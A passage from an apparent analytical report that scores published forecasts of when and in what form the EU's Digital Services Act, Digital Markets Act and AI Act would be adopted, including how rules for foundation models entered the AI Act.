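| Dec 2020 | Clifford Chance | Adoption in 18–24 months at the earliest | 22 months | Right |
| Dec 2020 | Clifford Chance | Application 3–6 months after adoption | 16 months after | +10 |
| Dec 2020 | Freshfields | Text final in 18–24 months | 22 months | 0 |
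| Dec 2020 | Freshfields | Application in early or mid-2023 | Feb 2024 | +8 |
| Dec 2020 | Steptoe | Up to two years | 22 months | Right |
| Dec 2020 | Beaune, in Landaburu | Completed in first half of 2022 | Deal Apr 2022, signature Oct 2022 | 0 or +4 |
| Dec 2020 | Politico, in PYMNTS | Final rules in 2023 at the earliest | Oct 2022 | Wrong |
| Winter 2020–21 | Albright Stonebridge Group | Adoption not before 2023 | Oct 2022 | Wrong |
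| Sept 2021 | Vestager, in Table.Media | Deal in spring 2022 | Apr 2022 | 0 |
| Sept 2021 | Vestager, in Table.Media | In force in Jan 2023 | Nov 2022 | −2 |
| Sept 2021 | Wicker | Law introduced in 2022 | Oct 2022 | 0 |
| Nov 2021 | Agence Europe | Deal in first half of 2022 | Apr 2022 | 0 |
| Jan 2022 | Vermeulen, in Hendrix | Deal between 8 April and early summer | 23 Apr 2022 | Right |
| Jan 2022 | Vermeulen, in Hendrix | Duties bind in first quarter of 2023 | Feb 2024 | +11 |
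| Early 2022 | O, in Electron Libre | Deal by mid-March | Apr 2022 | +1 |
| Early 2022 | French target, in Electron Libre | Deal by end of June | Apr 2022 | −2 |
| Mar 2022 | Vestager | In force in Oct 2022 | Nov 2022 | +1 |

The large errors are all in forecasts of when the law would start to apply. The Commission had proposed that the duties start three months after entry into force, and the forecasters appear to have assumed a gap of about that length. The final law allowed 15 months. The largest platforms had less time, since their duties began four months after the Commission designated them, as INTA's *DSA Committee Report* (2023) explained. For the first group that meant late August 2023, which would cut Vermeulen's error to +5 and Freshfields' to +2. Forecasters had treated the start date as a formality, but the institutions were negotiating it along with other parts of the law.

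### Why the DSA was quick

Parliament and the Council were both ready to negotiate the DSA 13 months after it was proposed, compared with 41 months for the GDPR. This 28-month difference accounts for nearly all of the 29 months by which the DSA was faster overall. Vestager called it "absolutely exceptional" for the Council to have a position within a year, according to Agence Europe's *DSA-DMA, Council of the EU ready to negotiate with European Parliament* (2021).

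The Council had less to argue about this time. Reuters reported in December 2020 that France, the Netherlands and Germany wanted tough rules, while the Czech government and Ireland were more cautious. According to DSA Observatory's *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act*, the ministers' text mostly clarified the Commission's draft and did not address the disputed question of tracking-based advertising. A large number of amendments is a poor predictor of delay. Members of Parliament tabled almost 3,000, close to the lower estimates for the GDPR, yet Parliament took half as long to reach its position.

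The DMA moved in step with the DSA:

| Step | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 15 Dec 2020 | 15 Dec 2020 |
| Council position | 25 Nov 2021 | 25 Nov 2021 |
| Parliament position | 20 Jan 2022 | 15 Dec 2021 |
| Provisional agreement | 23 Apr 2022 | 24 Mar 2022 |
| Parliament's final vote | 5 July 2022 | 5 July 2022 |
| Council's final vote | 4 Oct 2022 | 18 July 2022 |
| Signature | 19 Oct 2022 | 14 Sept 2022 |
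| Entry into force | 16 Nov 2022 | 1 Nov 2022 |
| General application | 17 Feb 2024 | 2 May 2023 |

Vestager had expected the DMA to take longer than the DSA, but it finished a month earlier. In January 2022 Public Matters doubted, in *Digital Services Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, that negotiators could reach a DMA deal by the end of March, but they reached one with a week to spare. The same commissioners and the same Council presidency handled both laws. The DMA negotiations also settled which law would deal with targeted advertising and minors, a question Vestager described as complicated. Pairing the two laws probably helped the DSA, though two laws are too few to show by how much.

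The French election affected the timing of the deal mostly at the end of negotiations. In February 2022, Table.Media's *DSA trilogue* (2022) reported that the pressure for a quick deal came mainly from the Council, while Parliament put thoroughness before speed. Table.Media's *Not child's play* (2022) reported that by 14 April both sides expected the 22 April trilogue to be the last. Without the election, France would still have wanted a deal by the end of its presidency in June, so the election probably brought the deal forward by about two months.

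Some of that time was later lost. In June, Table.Media's *DSA* (2022) described a dispute lasting several weeks over the French presidency's wording of the agreed text, which many members of Parliament rejected. The Council held its final vote on the DSA eleven weeks after its vote on the DMA.

A presidency's priorities also depend partly on how far a law has already progressed. PYMNTS's *EU Council May Push for DMA, DSA Approval Before Summer* suggested that France was concentrating on laws where consensus already existed, and that the AI Act and the Data Act might not be ready in time, as turned out to be the case.

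### What the forecasters missed in the text

Clifford Chance correctly predicted that the proposals were unlikely to be "materially watered down" and might be strengthened, but RANE's *The EU Seeks to Update Its Regulation of Big Tech* (2020) expected debates over the requirements and penalties to limit the effect on big tech companies. The maximum fine stayed at 6% of turnover. The proposal had 74 articles, and the final law has 93, according to WITA's *Digital Services Act Roadmap* (2023).

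None of the forecasters above named any of the five additions in the table below while they were still absent from the negotiating texts.

| Rule | Commission's proposal | Where the rule entered | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising aimed at minors | Transparency for all adverts | Parliament's position | No adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain the user is a minor |
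| Manipulative interface design | No ban | Parliament's position, as a general ban | Ban for online platforms, except where data protection or consumer law already applies |
| Search engines | No category of their own | Council's position | Very large ones have much the same duties as very large platforms |
| Supervisory fee | None | Probably trilogue | Yearly charge on the largest services, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income |
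| Crisis response | Voluntary protocols | Trilogue | Commission can require the largest services to act |

Critics of the proposal came closer to the final law than the forecasters did. In December 2020 Agence Europe reported that critics regretted that the draft had no limit on micro-targeting and no supervision at European level. Parliament later added limits on targeting, and the Council gave the Commission sole oversight of the largest platforms' special duties. But critics ask for many changes that are never made, so their complaints are better read as a list of possible changes than as predictions.

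Parliament's advertising rules came late. Vermeulen said left-wing members wanted to ban targeted advertising altogether but lacked a majority. Euractiv's *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act* (2022) reported that last-minute amendments had changed the text significantly before the plenary vote. Rogal's *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act* (2022) gave the vote as 530 to 78. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Agrees Draft Digital Services Act*, the text banned the use of minors' data and sensitive data for targeting, and required platforms to offer options with tracking-free advertising. The final law kept narrower versions of both bans but dropped the tracking-free options.

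"Dark patterns" are designs that push users into choices, for example by making the consent button more prominent than the one for refusing. In Amnesty International's *Open letter* (2022), 72 civil society groups urged governments to accept Parliament's ban, but the Council had added a recital, an explanatory passage, to protect "common and legitimate advertising practices". Agence Europe's *European Parliament/EU Council negotiations on EU rules for digital services prove arduous* reported that dark patterns and targeted advertising were both unresolved on the last day of talks. Vermeulen had reported that supporters hoped the ban would end cookie banners. The final law exempts practices that the GDPR covers, so it largely does not apply to those banners.

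The inclusion of search engines was easier to foresee. The DMA proposal, published the same day as the DSA proposal, listed them among the services it covered, so a reader of both drafts could have noticed the gap in the DSA. The Council's common position of November 2021 filled the gap by extending the duties of very large platforms to "very large search engines", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopts common position on Digital Services Act*.

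The supervisory fee came about because the Council put the Commission in charge of the largest services, and the Commission then needed money for the work. None of the predictions above included a fee paid by platforms, although the European Central Bank already charged the banks it supervised.

### The crisis response mechanism

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, just over three weeks after the DSA trilogues began. Neither Parliament's position nor the Council's contained an emergency power over platforms. The original proposal provided for voluntary "crisis protocols", which platforms would draw up with the Commission's encouragement. During the closed trilogues, the Commission proposed a new Article 27a that would let it demand action from the largest platforms in a crisis.

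Civil society groups publicly objected to the crisis response mechanism on 12 April 2022. In *New Crisis Response Mechanism and Other Last Minute Additions to the DSA* (2022), the digital rights network EDRi and its co-signatories also criticised a proposed Article 25a, which would have let national regulators treat smaller platforms as very large ones. Combined with the crisis response mechanism, this article could have extended the emergency measures well beyond the biggest companies. According to EDRi's *A new crisis response mechanism for the DSA*, 38 organisations backed the campaign.

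The American digital rights group EFF (2022) objected that the Commission alone would decide what counted as a crisis and could then demand undefined measures. The draft did not clearly define a crisis or set a strict end date, and EFF feared it would disproportionately limit free expression and access to information.

The groups also objected to the procedure. They said negotiators were working outside their mandates from Parliament and the Council, and that other members of Parliament would see the article only as part of a finished deal. Members who disagreed with the article would have to vote against the whole DSA, which the groups called a "take-it-or-leave-it choice" in a statement published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

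The deal on 23 April resolved some of these points. Access Now's *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* reported that the Commission could act only on a recommendation from the board of national regulators, and that measures would end after three months. The final law defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Platforms choose the specific measures themselves. The Commission must publish its decisions and report on them to Parliament and the Council, and it can extend the measures by at most three more months. Article 25a was left out of the law.

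Access Now still called the crisis response mechanism "incredibly alarming". The definition of a crisis is broad, and the Commission makes the decision after the board recommends one. No change to the wording could address the complaint about procedure.

The deal came only 58 days after the invasion and 11 days after the civil society statement. Unlike the GDPR clause that gained votes after the Snowden disclosures, Article 27a was not in any draft before the invasion, so forecasters could not have found it even by reading them closely. At most, they could have given some probability to an emergency power, based on the voluntary protocols and the recent pandemic.

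## Published predictions of when the AI Act would be adopted

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, 38 months after the Commission proposed it. Most observers who named a date in the first year expected a law by mid-2023. Forecasts became reliable only in 2023, when Parliament was close to settling its position.

### Forecasts of the date

In 2021 the Commission said on its web page about the proposal that the regulation could enter into force in the second half of 2022. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, an error of +20 months. Even if the AI Act had entered into force at the end of 2022, it would have passed faster than the DSA, which took 23 months although governments largely agreed on it. The date was probably partly a target, since the Commission had an interest in hurrying Parliament and the Council.

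Law firms and legal blogs initially predicted similar dates. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), published five days before the official proposal, said the duties could apply "as early as 2024", which implied adoption in 2022 given a two-year transition. Freshfields' *The EU's proposed AI Regulation* predicted 18 to 24 months of negotiation, and Clifford Chance's *The European Commission's AI Regulation* (2021) said adoption would take at least 18 to 24 months.

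Clifford Chance and Freshfields had both given the same estimate for the DSA a few months earlier. It was about right for that law but 14 months too short for the AI Act. Neither firm allowed extra time for the AI Act, although Clifford Chance called AI regulation a "controversial and thorny question" and Freshfields expected a protracted process.

Jones Day's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave the closest early forecast, two to three years, an error of +2 months. The firm did not explain its range, so it may have been lucky. Two other American firms gave no dates. Dechert, in *European Commission Proposes Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thought the process would take "a year or more", while Arnold & Porter, in *European Commission Proposes Legislation Regulating AI* (2021), expected it to be "lengthy and complex". Someone who assumed that the AI Act would take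 as long as the GDPR, the obvious precedent, would have predicted July 2025. That is an error of −13 months, about as large as Freshfields' but in the opposite direction.

In February 2022, lawyers at Covington wrote in Inside Global Tech's *EMEA AI Legislative and Regulatory Roundup 2021 and Forecast 2022* (2022) that the Act was a high priority for the Commission but that it "may be some time before it is finalized". Two months later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and data, predicted a date for each remaining stage in its *Expert explainer* (2022). It expected Parliament's committees to vote in October 2022, the full Parliament to vote in November and trilogues to start in December, with a law likely in the first half of 2023. The first three steps came six or seven months late. The law came twelve months late, because the trilogues and final approvals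 also took a year instead of the six months or so the institute had allowed.

In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Schuett expected the Council to adopt its position in late 2022 or early 2023, and it did so on 6 December 2022. Schuett also correctly thought the law was unlikely to enter into force before early 2023. It entered into force more than a year after that.

After the provisional agreement, forecasters mostly had to estimate how long the remaining formal steps would take. In its *Provisional Timeline for the AI Act* (2024), the Irish law firm William Fry expected the Act to be published in mid-2024. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to enter into force in May or June, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2024) expected it to become law in the second quarter. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic paper from April, predicted publication between May and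 July. The *Timeline of Developments* kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave June or July for publication.

In the table, "months ahead" is the time from the forecast to the actual event.

| Date made | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Months ahead | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission | In force in second half of 2022 | Aug 2024 | About 40 | +20 |
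| Apr 2021 | Jones Day | Adoption in 2–3 years | June 2024 | 38 | +2 |
| 2021 | Freshfields | Text final in 18–24 months | June 2024 | About 38 | +14 |
| May 2021 | Dechert | In force in a year or more | Aug 2024 | 39 | Right |
| May 2021 | Clifford Chance | Adoption in late 2022 or first half of 2023 at the earliest | June 2024 | 37 | Right |
| Apr 2022 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Law in first half of 2023 | June 2024 | 26 | +12 |
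| 2022 | Schuett | Not in force before early 2023 | Aug 2024 | At least 20 | Right |
| June 2023 | Parliament's target | Deal by end of 2023 | Dec 2023 | 6 | 0 |
| Early Feb 2024 | William Fry | Publication in mid-2024 | July 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| Mar 2024 | Future of Privacy Forum | In force in May or June 2024 | Aug 2024 | 5 | +2 |
| Spring 2024 | Sullivan & Cromwell | Law in second quarter of 2024 | June 2024 | 2–3 | 0 |
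| Apr 2024 | *Taxonomy to Regulation* | Publication between May and July 2024 | July 2024 | 3 | 0 |

Among forecasts precise enough for their error to be measured in months, those made more than two years ahead missed by 12 to 20 months, except Jones Day's. None of those made from June 2023 onward, a year before signature, missed by more than two months. The errors therefore fell below six months between April 2022 and June 2023. For forecasts of Parliament's own vote, they were below six months by February 2023.

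The early forecasts that missed each allowed about half the time needed. The Commission allowed at most 20 months for a process that took 39. The Ada Lovelace Institute allowed seven months for Parliament's vote, which took 14, and 14 months for the law, which took 26. Doubling the stated time would have brought all three forecasts within about two months of the actual time. It would also have made the DSA forecasts, which were correct at 18 to 24 months, wrong by more than a year. Doubling therefore helps only if a forecaster can tell early that a law will be slow, and with the AI Act the first signs of delay came from Parliament.

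### Two years in Parliament

Parliament took 26 months to reach a negotiating position on the AI Act, as long as it had taken on the GDPR and twice as long as on the DSA. The Council, which had delayed the GDPR, reached its position in less than 20 months.

Parliament spent the first months deciding which committee would lead. Freshfields had predicted "considerable debate" on this point because several committees had already prepared reports on AI. The committees for the internal market, civil liberties, legal affairs and industry all wanted a share of the work. In December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal, Parliament put the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly in charge. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

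The Council was already revising the text when Parliament's rapporteurs started drafting. Its experts began work under the Portuguese presidency in the spring of 2021, according to a report by the Council of the EU (2022). Slovenia, which took over the presidency in July, drafted a compromise on the first seven articles and three annexes. France continued with the requirements for high-risk systems in January 2022.

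Members of Parliament then tabled more than 3,000 amendments, which the rapporteurs had to merge into compromise wording, article by article. Two paragraphs on penalties in a draft dated 21 October (European Parliament, 2022) refer to about ten amendments. The draft was the eighth batch of compromises and circulated in the month when the committees had been due to vote. The DSA had attracted almost as many amendments, so their number explains only part of the delay. The joint arrangement probably caused more of the delay, since every compromise needed support in two committees with different priorities.

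The vote then slipped repeatedly in early 2023. In mid-February, Table.Media reported that the committees would vote in March. Reuters reported that Parliament was widely expected to vote at the end of that month, but that a five-hour meeting on 15 February had ended without agreement on basic principles. On 22 March, Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023) gave a new timetable in which talks would end in April after two more technical and three more political meetings. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* gave the new voting dates as 26 April for the committees and 31 May for the full Parliament.

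The committees missed that date too. On 19 April the rapporteurs cancelled the meeting that was meant to be decisive, and Wallace (2023) wrote in *AI Act talks in European Parliament will continue into May* that no vote would take place before May. The groups reached agreement on 27 April. The committees voted on 11 May, as Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* reported. The full Parliament voted on 14 June.

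| Date made | Source | Committee vote expected | Error in months | Full Parliament's vote expected | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Oct 2022 | +7 | Nov 2022 | +7 |
| Feb 2023 | Table.Media | Mar 2023 | +2 | – | – |
| Feb 2023 | Reuters | – | – | End of Mar 2023 | +3 |
| Spring 2023 | Agence Europe | 26 Apr 2023 | +1 | 31 May 2023 | +1 |
| 19 Apr 2023 | Wallace | May 2023 at the earliest | Right | – | – |
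| Late Apr 2023 | Agence Europe | 11 May 2023 | 0 | June 2023 | 0 |

Reporters gave different reasons for the April postponement. Negotiators told Table.Media that too many technical details were still open. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributed the delay to new AI systems that had made members reconsider their plans. Both explanations can be true, because the new systems raised the question of rules for foundation models, which added details to settle. ChatGPT may explain some of the slippage in 2023, but it cannot explain why Parliament's committees missed their October 2022 date, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022.

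### The deal of December 2023

Trilogues opened on the day of Parliament's vote, and Parliament announced that it wanted a deal by the end of 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council from July, had the same aim. The date mattered because Parliament's last session before the June 2024 elections was in late April, and lawyers and translators needed time to work on the text before then. A deal as late as January or February might still have been possible, but a much later one would probably have left the file to the next Parliament.

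Negotiators met in June and July and twice in October. On 10 November, Parliament's officials walked out of a technical meeting after France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv reported that day that the law was at risk unless the deadlock ended within days. The deadlock lasted about four weeks. Negotiators began the last trilogue on 6 December, worked through the night, adjourned, and reached agreement late on 8 December, so some sources date the deal to the 8th and others to the 9th. Police use of facial recognition was the other main dispute in those sessions.

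A warning that a law is "at risk" includes no probability, so it cannot be scored. The reporting was accurate about how serious the dispute was, but readers who inferred that the talks would probably fail, or that a deal would have to wait until 2024, were wrong. The approaching elections made collapse less likely, since both sides stood to lose more than two years of work.

Once trilogues had begun, the official target for a deal on the AI Act was December 2023, and negotiators met it. They also met the targets in place at that stage for the GDPR (December 2015) and the DSA (June 2022). Three laws are a small sample, but negotiators missed by four months to three years the targets that officials had set for the GDPR and the AI Act before trilogues.

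### Would the member states approve it?

The deal still needed the member states' approval, which was in doubt for several weeks. In December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly criticised the agreement for regulating AI models more strictly than Europe's competitors did. Germany's liberal digital minister, Volker Wissing, also had objections, and Italy had sided with France and Germany in November.

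Approval required 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the population, far more than the 35% needed to block approval. But the treaty also requires a blocking minority to include at least four countries, so the three needed one more. Abstaining would have been enough, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

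Governments also had little time to read the text. A draft leaked on 22 January 2024, less than two weeks before the ambassadors were due to vote. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* cited a report by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that national delegates would be able to study only the key articles. The short deadline could have delayed adoption by giving doubtful governments a reason to ask for more time, or helped it by leaving them no time to organise changes.

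Journalists covered the ambassadors' vote on 2 February as a contest, while lawyers tended to treat it as a formality. A timeline from the law firm William Fry skipped it, going straight from agreement on the text to the committee vote on 13 February and the full Parliament's vote in March. The lawyers were right, as the ambassadors approved the text unanimously after Germany announced its support on 30 January and France agreed in the last days before the vote.

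The lawyers also had precedent for their forecast, since the Council and Parliament nearly always approve provisional agreements. The doubts were still reasonable, because that same winter governments at first refused to approve two other agreements, one on the rights of platform workers and one on companies' duties to check their supply chains. Germany withheld its support both times, and governments approved weaker versions of both laws in March 2024. A careful forecaster in January would have considered approval of the AI Act somewhat less likely than is usual for a provisional agreement, and would have expected a refusal to lead to delay and further concessions more often than to the end of the law. With an election approaching, though, even a two-month delay would have put the law at risk.

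### The vote that came early

Parliament moved its final vote on the AI Act from April to 13 March 2024. This was the only step in the Act's passage that clearly happened earlier than its published date. IAPP reported the change based on the draft agenda. Members approved the Act by 523 votes to 46.

Parliament was able to vote a month earlier because it voted on a provisional version, which the EU's legal linguists had not yet translated or corrected. Agence Europe had reported this plan two days before the vote. Parliament made the corrections in April, using a procedure for fixing the wording of a text it has already approved. The early vote removed the risk of missing the last session before the elections, but it did not make the law take effect sooner, because the Council still had to wait for the corrected text.

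The Council voted on 21 May. The Official Journal published the Act more than seven weeks later, on 12 July, with 50,000 words, 113 articles and 13 annexes, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2024).

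## How rules for foundation models entered the AI Act, and who foresaw them

In November 2023, a dispute over rules for foundation models nearly stopped the AI Act. These are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and other companies can build into many products. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for them, but the final law has a chapter on them, which calls them general-purpose AI models. Campaigners had asked for such rules since 2021, but none described the form they would take.

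### From rules on uses to rules on models

The proposal regulated AI systems according to their "intended purpose". For example, it classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk but set no requirements for spam filters. Boine and Rolnick (2023) criticised how heavily the proposal relied on this idea in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. The think tank Bruegel called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models" because it followed EU product law, which assumes that each product has one clear purpose. A language model can both draft emails and screen applicants. Under the proposal, a company that turned the model into a screening tool would have had to show that the tool met the rules, although only the model's developer knew what data the model had been trained on.

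Some in industry liked the focus on uses. CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, welcomed an approach that covered high-risk uses "while not regulating the AI technology itself" (CIPL 2021).

General-purpose AI first appeared in a draft of the Act on 29 November 2021, when Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, sent the other governments the *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, developers could put general-purpose systems on the market without having to meet any of the Act's requirements. A company that later sold or used such a system for a purpose the Act covered would take on the provider's duties instead.

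France reversed this in the spring. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted Article 52a and put duties on developers whose systems "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. They would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. They could check their own compliance, but would have to keep the documentation for ten years and help the companies that built on their systems.

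The French draft exempted small and medium-sized firms, and it let any developer escape the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. This exclusion had to be made in good faith and did not count if there was good reason to expect misuse. The draft's definition covered any system meant for "generally applicable functions" such as image or speech recognition, including open-source ones, so it would have caught many products far more modest than a large language model.

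The Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022 was weaker. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had specified how in an implementing act, a detailed rule made under powers the law grants. The Commission would first have to consult and assess the likely impact. Ministers adopted this position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the member states' ambassadors had settled the text on 18 November, so the release cannot have prompted it.

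The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, in a text that passed by 499 votes to 28, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Its Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its use and whether or not it was open source. Before release, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts;
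- check the data for bias, and test the model's performance and security throughout its development;
- design the model to save energy, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database;
- write documentation that lets other companies meet their own duties.

Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or video, also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

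| Date | Text | Who had duties | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2021 | Commission's proposal | Providers and users of systems for listed purposes | Nothing specific to general-purpose AI |
| Nov 2021 | Slovenian draft | Companies that adapt a general-purpose system to a listed purpose | Their ordinary duties; none for the original developer |
| May 2022 | French draft | Larger developers whose systems could serve a high-risk purpose | Most of the high-risk requirements |
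| Dec 2022 | Council's position | Developers whose systems could serve a high-risk purpose | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission had specified them |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | All developers of foundation models | Risk reduction, testing, documentation, registration; more for generative AI |
| Nov 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Developers of foundation models | A code of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
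| June 2024 | Final Act | All developers of general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful | Documentation and copyright duties; testing and risk reduction for the top tier |

The European Parliamentary Research Service says both the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Council brought general-purpose AI into the negotiations, but Parliament proposed regulating the model itself, regardless of its use.

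### The dispute of November 2023

By October 2023 negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would place stricter duties on more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy rejected it. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the rejection to pressure from their domestic AI companies, the best known of which were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

In a joint paper circulated on 18 November, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and that the law should therefore regulate applications, following the logic of the Commission's original proposal. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this arrangement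 "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

The main disagreement was over who can correct a model's faults. If a company can make a system safe for its own use, regulating how AI is used is enough, and regulating models only burdens the few European developers trying to catch up with American ones. But if a fault comes from the training data, the companies that build on the model may have no way to find or correct it. Supporters of binding rules also doubted that a code without sanctions would change anything. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure".

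Observers made several poor forecasts during those weeks. According to TechInformed, Reuters had reported that the agreement between the three governments was expected to "accelerate negotiations at the European level". The agreement did not speed them up, since the negotiators finished at the trilogue they had already planned. Agence Europe wrote that a graduated compromise seemed "for the time being, to be receding", but negotiators agreed on one about three weeks later. Taylor Wessing's warning that the whole Act could be at risk cannot be scored, and neither can Euractiv's earlier warning.

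Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said on 15 November that negotiators could also take foundation models out of the text and leave them to a future EU body and to implementing acts, though he did not want this. The result would have resembled the Council's position of the year before. The final Act puts the main duties in the text and lets the Commission adjust the details.

According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, the ambassadors were due to discuss a Spanish compromise on 1 December that the three countries did not support. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) before the last trilogue listed twelve political topics still to settle, including foundation models.

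### What the final chapter kept

The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires every developer of such a model to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements.

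The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties of developers in this tier. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The open-source exception does not apply to these models.

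The final chapter is lighter for most developers than Parliament's article. It drops the requirements for a quality management system, energy-saving design and safeguards against illegal content, and the duties to reduce risks and involve independent experts no longer apply to every model. The duty to publish a training summary became broader and now covers all content, not only copyrighted works.

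The chapter is much stricter than the November 2023 paper. Its duties are binding, and the Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without waiting for repeated breaches. The three governments still got part of what they wanted, because developers may use an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

Negotiators added the two tiers and the computing-power threshold in trilogue. Neither negotiating position had such a threshold, so a forecaster who expected the outcome to lie between the two would have missed it. The idea was already known, however, because a US executive order of 30 October 2023 had set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's, for a duty to report to the government. Negotiators also had to settle how to treat open-source models in the last days. A December draft, the *Compromise proposal on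 general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted openly published models from most duties, but part of its wording was still in square brackets, which usually mark text that is not yet agreed.

The Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold as technology changes, and the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

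### Who asked for the rules, and who predicted them

The earliest calls for change came during the public consultation on the proposal. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) cited biased text from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, and asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses. Six days later Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) made the more general argument, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, that the law's method of identifying high-risk systems might need to adapt over time. The final Act partly addressed this by letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses.

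The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, was more specific. It wrote to Benifei in October 2021 that the proposal overlooked AI systems "with indeterminate uses" and would create "a profound loophole" (ICCL, *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?*, 2021). The Slovenian draft, which came a month later, arguably wrote that loophole into the text.

The campaign grew in 2022. In March the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told members of Parliament that the draft was not future-proof. According to Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022), he argued that leaving out general-purpose systems would shift responsibility and liability to the European companies using them. In May the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued at length for covering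 these systems, with GPT-3 and DeepMind's language model Gopher among its examples. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), the paper's core argument was that software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover such systems by default and make their creators share responsibility.

In June 2022, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued that the Council's first partial compromise still failed to address the harms from general-purpose systems. On 25 October, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, ten civil society groups, including EDRi and Access Now, called for duties that would bind developers in advance (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

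Two organisations account for most of the early calls. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads and Risto Uuk worked for, published the August 2021 paper, the May 2022 paper and the open letter. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. A forecaster who counted each document as a separate sign of pressure would have overestimated how much pressure there was.

Business groups opposed the rules. BusinessEurope, which represents national employers' federations, argued in a statement on the Council's planned position that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The last large intervention before Parliament's vote was *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, which a group of AI researchers released in April 2023. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to Tech Policy Press'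 *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. The signatories wanted the Act to cover a wide range of technologies, not only chatbots.

Most of these people were asking for something without predicting that it would happen, so the table separates demands from forecasts.

| Date | Who | Demand or forecast | Claim | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | CIPL | Demand | Regulate uses and not the technology | Not met |
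| Aug 2021 | Future of Life Institute | Demand | Assess the risks of all intended uses | Partly met: a broad risk assessment for the top tier only |
| Oct 2021 | ICCL | Demand | Cover systems with indeterminate uses | Partly met, through the duties on models |
| Mar 2022 | Tegmark, in Science Times | Demand | Do not shift liability to companies using the systems | Partly met: developers must inform them, but they still answer for high-risk uses |
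| May 2022 | Future of Life Institute | Demand | Cover general-purpose AI by default | Met |
| Oct 2022 | Ten groups, in Open Future | Demand | Bind developers in advance | Met, with light duties for most |
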